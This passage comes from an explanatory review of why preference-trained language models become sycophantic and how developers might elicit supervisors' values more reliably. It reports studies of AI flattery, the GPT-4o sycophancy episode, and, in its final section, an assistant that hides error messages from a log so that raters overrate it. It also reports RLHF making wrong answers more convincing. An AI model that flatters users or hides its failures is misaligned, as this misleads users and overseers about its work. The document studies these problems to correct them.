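Training can make agreement less common even when raters prefer it in most comparisons. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers are tactful and beat a correction 60% of the time, while the other 10% are grovelling and win only 1% of the time. Raters then prefer agreement in 54% of comparisons, but its average log-odds of winning is about −0.09, because the grovelling answers lose so heavily. Very light training would therefore make agreement slightly less common. At β = 1, however, the grovelling answers almost disappear, and the tactful ones raise agreement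 from 30% to 37%. The average log-odds thus predicts only the effect of light training. Under stronger training, the highest-scoring answers of each kind matter most.

Shapira and colleagues also measured how public reward models score agreement. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer, and had a language model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. The researchers then generated several replies to each question and kept only the highest-scoring one. As they generated more replies per question, agreement became more common on the questions where agreeing replies had scored higher and less common on the rest.

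This supports the third premise but is weaker evidence about the second. A reward model may score a false answer highly because raters liked agreement, or because it fails to detect that the answer is false. Corrections also scored higher on average for most questions, so raising scores may reduce agreement on many of them. Sharma and colleagues similarly found that optimising answers for the reward model used to train Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, increased some forms of sycophancy and decreased others.

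Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran a training experiment in which the reward was known. They trained copies of a small language model using scores from another language model, the judge, which followed written instructions. The instructions came in pairs, one emphasising a value, such as supportiveness or social harmony, and the other emphasising its opposite. For social harmony, the judge was instructed to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

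After ten training steps, copies trained to emphasise the values gave inappropriate agreement 0.3 percentage points more often than their partners. After 1,000 steps the difference was 3 points (39.9% against 36.9%), and it was positive for all 20 values. The researchers had picked values likely to favour agreement. Among 20 randomly chosen values, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it. The experiment therefore shows that training amplifies a reward for agreement, but it does not show how often developers create such a reward by accident.

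### Sycophancy before preference training

If ratings were the main source of sycophancy, it should be mild in models that haven't yet been trained on them. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Don't Blame The Preferences* with SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, three small models whose developers released copies from each stage of training. Such models first learn to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection, then to imitate example answers to requests (instruction tuning). Developers train them on pairs of preferred and rejected answers only after these two stages.

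The researchers used three tests of sycophancy. The table shows each model's score immediately before and after preference training.

| Test | SmolLM3 | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer when the user objects | 53.4% → 48.0% | 60.5% → 63.8% | 50.9% → 45.1% |
| Sides with the user's stated opinion | 91.8% → 91.8% | 79.6% → 81.8% | 84.8% → 92.0% |
| Validates the user in personal and moral matters | 76.6% → 74.2% | 83.9% → 87.9% | 74.5% → 73.7% |

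Preference training increased sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points, but reduced it in four others and made no difference in one. The average change over all nine was +0.3 points. By contrast, scores on the third test were 27 to 35 points higher after instruction tuning than after the first stage. The largest later increase, 11.7 points on the opinion test, came when OLMo 3's developers rewarded answers that a program could check, without using preferences.

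Some of what the table counts is not sycophancy in the stricter sense. The third test counts emotional support, which a frightened parent may deserve, and a model may side with an opinion because the opinion is reasonable. The first test measures sycophancy more clearly, since the model had the right answer and gave it up. On that test, preference training helped two of the three models.

Yang and colleagues also looked for a pattern in each model's internal activity that distinguishes agreeing with a user from disagreeing. In all three models, preferred answers in the training data matched this pattern more than rejected ones, so the preference data did favour agreement somewhat. The instruction-tuning examples matched it about as strongly on average, and the models saw 7 to 43 times as many of them as preference examples.

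### What small open models can show about commercial ones

These results show that a model can become very sycophantic before its own preference training, and that such training doesn't always make it more sycophantic. Ratings may contribute more to sycophancy in ChatGPT or Claude than they did here.

Human ratings may have shaped the open models indirectly. Larger commercial models, already trained on preferences, wrote many of the example answers used in instruction tuning. Some of the sycophancy present after instruction tuning could therefore have come from raters. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't measure this influence because the commercial training data is secret.

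The preferences in the study may also differ from those of human raters. Tülu 3's developers, for example, had a language model judge the answers in its preference data. Commercial developers can use feedback from millions of customers and train much harder on it. The dam example shows how much the strength of training matters. With a 60% preference for agreement, light training would produce only a small increase like those in the table.

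Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 mostly commercial models from five companies with 3,298 messages designed to elicit unwarranted agreement. The models agreed between 0.2% and 48% of the time, depending on the model. All five companies train on preferences in some form, so a developer can evidently end up with a model that rarely agrees with false claims, regardless of what raters prefer.

Sycophancy can also increase after training. When the researchers put a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 points, while a profile of somebody else made little difference. No rater was involved in that change, although earlier ratings may have made the models more responsive to such profiles.

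### GPT-4o in April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy in a commercial model began on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing it on 28 April.

OpenAI first attributed the sycophancy to focusing too much on short-term feedback and not fully considering how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time (*Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 2025). In a later, more specific explanation quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI concluded that together they weakened the main reward signal,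 "which had been holding sycophancy in check" (quoted in Futurism, *Flattening Flattery*).

This could happen even if the main signal still favoured honest answers. Suppose that signal scores a correction one point above agreement, while users' clicks score agreement two points above a correction. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the combined reward favours the correction by 0.4 points. If that weight falls to 60%, the combined reward favours agreement by 0.2 points. In the formula above, with β = 10 and a model that initially agreed 30% of the time, that change would raise agreement from less than 1% to 76%.

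OpenAI also had evidence that might have stopped the release. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", though nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy. The company went ahead because the model did well in A/B tests, which give different versions to different users and compare their reactions. If users like being agreed with, such a test will favour the sycophantic version for the same reason their clicks did.

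The episode is good evidence that feedback from users can make a commercial model more sycophantic, and that developers can miss this. It doesn't show how much the clicks contributed on their own, because OpenAI changed several things at once and described its explanation as an early assessment. Users who click are rating answers to their own questions, while paid raters judge answers to other people's. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this increases the reward for agreement, because a rater who shares the user's mistake will think the correction is wrong. Chatbot Arena's large gap on invalid moral claims fits the conjecture, though its overall gap is smaller than HH-RLHF's.

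### How agreeable advice changes the people who rate it

Agreement may also change what people believe, and so affect the ratings they give. Myra Cheng and colleagues studied this in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science* in 2026. They first compared leading AI models with people who gave advice on personal conflicts. The models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than the people did. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that the models did so even when the behaviour was unsafe or unethical.

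Cheng and her colleagues ran a set of experiments that randomly assigned participants to agreeable or less agreeable AI advice. Some participants imagined themselves on the side of a dispute that outside readers had judged to be in the wrong. Others discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI system. Those who received agreeable advice became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or repair the relationship. They also rated the advice as better, trusted the system more and were more willing to use it again.

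These participants' ratings were a poor guide to the quality of the advice. Those who were in the wrong gave higher ratings to the advice that left them more mistaken. Flattery between people similarly improves the recipient's opinion of the flatterer.

A developer who trains on such ratings could create a feedback loop, in which agreeable answers make raters surer of themselves and so more inclined to prefer agreement. Suppose that raters' preference for agreement in the dam example rose from 60% to 65% after they had used an agreeable model. Training at a strength of 5 would then bring agreement to 90% instead of 76%. The size of this effect in practice is unknown. The participants gave their opinions after brief exchanges about personal conflicts, where they had a stake in being right, while someone paid to rate a stranger's question about a leaking dam has much less reason to care who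 is right.

### Which premises stand

The third premise has the best support. Both the mathematics and the training experiments indicate that optimising a reward that favours agreement will make a model agree more.

The first premise is true of some raters and some claims. Raters in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena tend to favour agreement even where it is unwarranted, while those in Community Alignment show almost no such tendency. The second premise is likely to hold wherever the first does, because reward models learn to predict raters' choices. But a reward model can favour a false answer even if its raters were unbiased, since it may not have learned the relevant facts.

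The fourth premise is false for the three open models, unless much of their sycophancy came from the commercial models that wrote their training examples. It remains undecided for commercial models. The GPT-4o case shows that user feedback can contribute to a sudden increase in sycophancy, but not that it explains the sycophancy that was there before. A developer who corrected only the ratings could still train a model on thousands of example answers that agree too readily.

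## Applying elicitation practice to supervisors of AI

The practices that elicitors use with engineers and volcanologists might also help a developer whose raters sometimes reward replies that agree with them, but many of these practices require a question with a right answer. A supervisor who chooses between two replies usually combines a belief about what each reply would cause with a view about which result is better. The table shows how well each practice transfers to both kinds of judgement.

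| Practice | Judgements of fact | Judgements of value |
|---|---|---|
| Defining the criterion | Intact | Altered: wording can fix what to judge, but nobody can look up the answer |
| Test items with known answers | Intact | Not at all, except to check that people are reading |
| Private ratings | Intact | Intact |
| Hiding which reply matches the rater's view | Altered: developers can hide labels, but not what a reply claims | Altered, for the same reason |
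| Repeated items | Intact | Intact, but they measure only stability |
| Performance weighting | Defensible | Contested |

Raters can interpret a criterion such as "choose the more honest reply" in different ways. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord et al., 2024) describes three meanings of honesty: matching claims to the strength of the evidence, choosing words the listener won't misread, and speaking in line with one's authentic self. A blunt reply could be authentic but easy to misread, so the instructions have to specify which meaning raters should apply.

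To test raters on facts, a developer can include pairs of replies in which one contains a known error. Some of the replies with errors should sound confident, because Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo reported in 2023 that a reply's assertiveness skewed how many factual errors crowdworkers perceived in it. If a developer writes an answer key for questions about values, the test only measures whether raters share the developer's values.

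Private rating takes little effort because most supervisors already work alone. However, they all read the same guidelines, and if those include an example in which the cautious reply wins, every supervisor gets the same anchor. The developer can check for anchoring by having some supervisors judge a batch before they see any examples.

It is easy to hide the source of a reply from the person rating it. In *AI and My Values* (2026), participants rated replies from four AI personas before learning which persona wrote each one. One persona drew on the participant's own chat history, one on the participant's answers to a values questionnaire, and one was random. The fourth had values opposite to the participant's. It was a useful control because if people accept a persona with opposite values as a good likeness of themselves, their approval of the other personas means little.

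Agreement is harder to hide, because raters can see when a reply shares their opinion. The developer can remove the user's opinion from the request, or record raters' opinions a few days before they rate and compare how people on each side score the same reply. Some of the difference in scores will reflect a sincere belief that the reply is correct, so the difference is an upper limit on the effect of agreement.

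Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeated and reworded items for AI ratings, where they work as they do in other surveys of values. A developer can also compare the rules people state with their judgements of particular cases. In an experiment in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023), one participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk" but later accepted one ending in ".edu". An interviewer who notices such a conflict can ask another question about it.

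### Separating facts from values

*Chain of Alignment* (Konya, Ovadya and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who wants a person in a health crisis to survive but has no medical training, so she may prefer the wrong AI reply. If she does, a developer who trains a model on her choice treats her medical mistake as part of her values.

Konya and colleagues asked the public about goals and asked experts to predict which rules would achieve them. About 600 Americans helped write objectives for a language model's answers to mental health questions and voted on them. Seven mental health experts refined the objectives and worked out rules that they expected to achieve them. The final sets of objectives had the support of 96% to 98% of the public. An earlier project by some of the same researchers asked people about a policy for the model's behaviour and reached 76% support.

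Separating facts from values may explain part of that difference, as the researchers suspect. But they also kept only objectives that more than 75% of voters supported, and it is easier to agree that a model should prevent suicide than to agree on how.

The link from objectives to rules was weaker. For each rule and objective, the researchers took the share of experts who thought the rule would help and subtracted the share who thought it would hurt. The difference averaged 0.35 on a scale from −1 to 1. A language model then graded 65 replies against the rules, and its grades correlated at 0.84 with experts' judgements of how well the replies served the objectives. This shows that a model can apply such rules much as experts would, but it does not show that users fare better.

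### A risky medical question, from instruction to rule

Suppose someone has taken paracetamol all day for toothache, probably more than the packet allows. They feel fine and ask an AI assistant whether to take two more. The developer wants to know how the assistant should answer. The supervisor, Priya, first says, "Be careful with medical questions, but don't lecture people." This is vague, because a refusal, a brief warning and an instruction to call a poison service could all count as careful.

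The interviewer therefore asks what Priya wants to happen to the user. She wants the assistant to catch dangerous overdoses, give people in pain a useful answer, and not make anybody feel stupid. She then proposes a rule that the assistant should recommend urgent help only if the user feels ill.

That rule combines a value with a prediction. When the interviewer asks for her reasons, Priya says that a dangerous dose makes people ill within hours. This factual claim is wrong. People who have taken a dangerous amount of paracetamol often feel well for the first day, but the antidote works best within about eight hours of the overdose.

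Before correcting her, the interviewer asks what she would want if the claim were true and what she would want if it were false. If dangerous doses always caused early symptoms, she would wait for symptoms. If they often didn't, she would want everyone who might have exceeded the limit to get urgent advice. Her goal is the same in both cases, so the error is in her facts. Asking first also makes her less likely to adopt a doctor's preferences along with the doctor's facts.

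Next, the interviewer asks how many unnecessary calls to a poison service Priya would accept to avoid missing one dangerous overdose. She says 200. If *p* is the chance that the user is in danger, urgent advice is worthwhile when 200*p* > 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above 1/201 (about 0.5%). Suppose Priya puts *p* at 0.1%, while a panel of toxicologists, weighted by their scores on test questions, puts it at 2%.

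| Whose estimate of the danger | Chance of danger | Priya's threshold | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priya's | 0.1% | 0.5% | Answer without urgent advice |
| The toxicologists' | 2% | 0.5% | Give urgent advice |

Using the toxicologists' estimate changes the rule but not Priya's values. She also doesn't need to be sure about the number 200, because urgent advice remains the better choice as long as she would accept more than 49 unnecessary calls.

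The interviewer drafts a more precise rule. If an adult may have taken more than the packet's daily limit, the reply begins by telling them to take no more and to contact a poison service now, even if they feel well. It then suggests what to do about the toothache and doesn't comment on their behaviour.

To check the rule, Priya judges 20 new messages without seeing what it would recommend. Some are reworded versions of others, and some vary features that shouldn't matter, such as whether the user is rude, grateful or convinced that the dose was safe. Suppose she agrees with the rule in 18 cases. In the other two, a parent asks about a child, which the rule doesn't cover, and a novelist asks about a character, for which the rule would recommend urgent advice. The interviewer revises the rule and tries it on fresh messages, because the old ones influenced the wording. The developer then has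 to test the trained model, because it may not follow the rule Priya approved.

### Methods that ask for more than a rating

Interviews like Priya's take too long for people to conduct thousands of them, so several research groups have used language models as interviewers. Li and colleagues call their method generative active task elicitation. GPT-4 interviewed people for up to five minutes on one of three topics: which articles they would like to read, which email addresses a website should accept, or when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread. It asked open questions, asked yes-or-no questions, or invented cases for people to judge. Other participants wrote a paragraph about what they wanted.

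The 388 participants then answered new questions, and GPT-4 predicted their answers from what they had said or written. The predictions were better after an interview than after a written paragraph in six of ten comparisons, and in seven of ten when the score also rewarded speed. Interviews with yes-or-no questions beat writing on every topic, although the study was too small to establish this for the moral question. The advantage is modest, but supervisors can get it with little extra effort, since participants found the interviews no more demanding than writing. Li and colleagues also tried replacing the participants with simulated people. The simulations gave realistic answers about articles and emails but not about stealing bread, so they are a poor substitute for real people where values matter most.

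A conversation with a model might also change the values it is meant to reveal. Li and colleagues compared the later answers of people who had been interviewed with those of people who had written a paragraph, and saw no sign of such a change. But they had only 20 to 30 people for each method and topic, so they could easily have missed a shift of ten percentage points on a question.

*Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that talking to a model temporarily shifted people's value priorities towards a personal focus. The study randomly assigned 200 adults either to discuss a dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, or to read a fixed AI-written reply to the dilemma. Both groups read AI-written text, so the conversation itself seems to have caused the shift. If such shifts are temporary, an elicitor can ask again after a few days and rely on the later answer.

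In *Beyond Value Elicitation* (2025), participants played a role-playing game about privacy. A few days later, they answered ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether they would scan a code on a flyer to get a discount at a café. The researchers compared these answers with a language model's predictions. Ten questions are a weak test of the predictions for any one person, because guessing would get about five right.

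Klingefjord and colleagues developed moral graph elicitation to learn the values behind people's opinions. They had 500 Americans each choose one of three difficult requests to an AI system, such as a Christian girl's question about whether to have an abortion. GPT-4 asked each person what they would pay attention to when answering the request, then summarised their reply on a "values card". One card might describe helping the girl find people with more life experience, and another might describe helping her choose without pressure.

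Participants then read stories, also written by GPT-4, in which somebody moved from one value to another, and voted on whether that person had become wiser. If most said yes, the researchers drew an arrow between the two values. The resulting graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, and 89% of participants thought their own value had a fair position in it.

The stories are the weakest part of the method. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so people may have been responding to a persuasive story. Showing other participants an equally persuasive story about the opposite change would reveal how much the storytelling affects their answers. Klingefjord and colleagues also sketch ways to train a model on the graph but don't test any of them.

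In Constitutional AI, a language model judges replies by a written list of principles, called a constitution, and so takes over much of the human raters' work. For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 1,002 American adults to propose principles and vote on each other's proposals. They removed duplicates and unsuitable statements, then selected from the remaining 275 those with the broadest support until they had 95 distinct ideas. This matched the number in the constitution of Anthropic, which trained the models. They then trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same.

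The two models did about equally well on tests of language, mathematics and helpfulness, and the public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. When asked whether the Moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why scientists accept that the landing was real, while the other declined to answer.

The study didn't directly measure whether either model followed its principles, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how well such a model follows any specific principle. Some of the principles, such as "Choose the response that has the most good qualities", would also fail Howard's clarity test. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left the model to decide what to do when principles conflict. A list that calls for both caution and helpfulness doesn't specify how much of one to trade for the other, as Priya did with her ratio of 200 unnecessary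 calls to one missed overdose.

### Whose values count

Weighting toxicologists by their scores on test questions is defensible, but questions about values have no true answers to score against. If Priya would accept 200 unnecessary calls and another supervisor, Tom, would accept only 20, a developer who gives Priya's answer more weight has decided that her values should count for more.

Developers can weight supervisors' judgments without calling it weighting. In 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described hiring about 40 contractors to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They selected applicants partly by how often they agreed with the researchers about which texts were sensitive and which replies were better. Agreement with a knowledgeable researcher is a reasonable test of whether someone can spot a factual error, but when the question is what counts as offensive, it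 favours people who share the researchers' values.

Removing careless raters can affect whose values count. If people who read English less fluently give less consistent ratings, a filter for consistency will remove a larger share of them, and any values they tend to share will be underrepresented. A developer should check who fails the filter and try clearer wording before excluding anybody.

Giving everybody an equal vote avoids these problems but can produce a kind of majority rule, which is the objection *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) makes to Collective Constitutional AI. Huang and colleagues tried to limit this by sorting participants into groups with similar voting patterns and scoring each statement by multiplying together the share of each group that supported it. If one group is twice as large as the other, and 95% of the larger group and 60% of the smaller one support a statement,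 overall support is 83%, but the score is 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57. The effective cut-off was 0.72, so the smaller group can block the statement. But the researchers found only two groups, and the method doesn't protect a minority whose members are scattered across both, such as people with a particular disability.

Klingefjord and colleagues aim to let expertise influence the result without giving anyone's vote more weight. They rank values with PageRank, the algorithm Google developed to rank web pages. A value ranks highly if people judge it wiser than other values that themselves rank highly. They tested this on the question of abortion, treating women who had considered an abortion as the experts. The value these women expressed most often, "Informed Autonomy", rose to the top under PageRank but slipped slightly in a count of direct votes.

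This evidence is thin because it concerns a single value from about 13 conversations. Treating personal experience as the relevant expertise is also a judgement about whose values should count, and a priest or an obstetrician might propose a different test.

### Why choices alone don't reveal values

Even a perfect record of Priya's choices wouldn't reveal her values unless the developer assumed something about her mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue for this in six steps:

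1. A person's behaviour comes from a goal, *R*, and a planner, *p*, which is whatever turns the goal into actions, including the person's biases. The behaviour is *p*(*R*).
2. An observer sees only the behaviour. In the best case, the observer can predict what the person would do in every situation.
3. For any goal, there is some planner that would produce exactly that behaviour.
4. Explanations that predict the same actions in every situation can't be separated by further observation.
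5. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't pick out the right one.
6. The observer therefore needs assumptions about people's goals or errors that don't come from behaviour alone.

The table gives four explanations of why Priya always chooses replies that warn about overdoses.

| Priya's goal | How she turns it into choices |
|---|---|
| Keep users safe | She picks the reply that serves her goal best |
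| Harm users | She picks the reply that serves her goal worst |
| None | She has a fixed habit of picking these replies |
| Pick exactly these replies | She picks the reply that serves her goal best |

In the second row, Priya is perfectly anti-rational and has the opposite goal, so she makes the same choices as in the first row. If −*p* is a planner that treats every goal as its opposite, then −*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*). An AI system that adopted the second explanation and tried to help Priya would harm users.

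The fifth step is the most surprising, because a preference for simplicity usually rules out absurd theories. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Adding just two minus signs to a program for the first row turns it into a program for the second, so the two are about equally simple. The last two rows are close to the simplest explanations possible, because they contain little beyond a description of the behaviour. A realistic account of Priya would be longer, since it would also have to specify how strongly each bias affects her.

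The claim that realistic accounts are more complex is a conjecture, and the measure of simplicity depends on choosing a reasonable programming language. But the case of the opposite goal doesn't need the conjecture, and that case alone shows that simplicity can't separate a person's values from their errors.

The argument also applies to what Priya says she wants, because speech is behaviour too. An anti-rational Priya who wanted to harm users would say that she wanted to keep them safe. Nobody would believe that Priya is like this, but only because people already assume that others mostly pursue what they say they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call such beliefs normative assumptions. They cite how often people agree about who is being irrational as evidence that we share these assumptions.

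The usual reward-model formula assumes that people's mistakes are random, so it treats any systematic mistake as a value. One solution is to model particular errors explicitly. Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman modelled false beliefs and susceptibility to temptation, and inferred people's errors and goals together. In one of their examples, somebody heading for a vegetarian café goes into a doughnut shop on the way. A person who had wanted doughnuts all along would have gone to a closer shop, so the route suggests that this person wanted the café but gave in to temptation. The weakness of this approach is that the researcher has to know which errors to include.

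A system could instead learn what errors people make from test cases in which their goal is known. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019 with simulated people. One version learned from tasks with known goals and applied what it had learned to tasks with unknown goals, on the normative assumption that errors carry over from one task to another. The other started from the normative assumption that people are nearly rational. Learning people's errors could work better than assuming the wrong ones, but the approximations needed to learn them reduced accuracy by more than the learning improved it.

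Priya's interview similarly included a question with a known answer, the one about symptoms, which exposed a factual error. Her ratio of 200 to 1 can't be tested this way. The interviewer could call it a mistake only if it conflicted with something else that Priya believes or wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann also suggest examining how a person reaches a choice. Suppose a poker player, Alice, calls a bet. She may want to win money and think her hand is stronger than her opponent's, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think his is stronger. The first explanation fits better if her reasoning starts from the cards, and the second if it starts from his confident manner. This method requires knowing what each step in her reasoning represents, which is difficult with a human brain, though asking people for their reasons is a rough substitute.

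### When supervisors can't see everything

Supervisors' choices are even harder to interpret when the supervisors see only part of what an AI system did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses an assistant that installs software while the rater sees only a log. The assistant can run a command that keeps error messages out of the log. If the log contains nothing about the software, the rater can't tell whether the assistant skipped the installation or tried, failed and hid the error.

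Suppose an installation succeeds half the time. A success is worth 6 points to the rater, a visible failure −3, a hidden failure −5 and no attempt 0. When the log has no entry for the installation, the rater thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure and an 80% chance that the assistant did nothing, so a missing entry seems worth −1 on average.

| What the assistant does | True average value | Average value to the rater |
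|---|---|---|
| Skips the installation | 0 | −1 |
| Tries and shows any errors | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Tries and hides any errors | 0.5 | 2.5 |

Training on this rater's choices would teach the assistant to hide errors, unless the rater thought that silence meant a hidden failure more than 60% of the time.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation: the system gets a higher score by making people overestimate how well it did. The opposite problem is overjustification, in which the system wastes effort proving that it did well. If a rater is too suspicious of silence, for example, the assistant may fill the log with details the rater would rather not read. They prove that if the behaviour that looks best to raters isn't the best, it must involve at least one of these problems. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same log.

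A developer who knew what raters believe when they see a silent log could correct for those beliefs. In four tests with simulated raters, ordinary training never produced the best behaviour, while training that accounted for the raters' beliefs produced it in three. The researchers attributed one of those three results to luck, because the ratings didn't contain enough information to identify the right answer. When the assistant succeeds at its task, the log looks the same whether or not it had turned error messages off. The ratings therefore give only the average value of the two cases, and a model fitted to them could wrongly represent the rater as liking hidden errors. Real raters' beliefs also differ and are hard to measure.

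In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found a similar problem in experiments with people, who had three to ten minutes to judge a model's answers to reading questions and programming problems. RLHF made the answers more convincing but no more accurate, and the rate at which people approved wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points for reading and 18 for programming. In 2025, Leon Lang and Patrick Forré examined how a developer might interpret feedback without knowing the rater's beliefs exactly, but their work is mostly theoretical.

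Another proposal, by Alex Mallen and Nora Belrose, is to combine many cheap judgements based on partial information with a few expensive ones based on full information. For the paracetamol rule, supervisors could judge most replies from the text alone, and toxicologists could follow up with a small sample of users to find out who had really been in danger.
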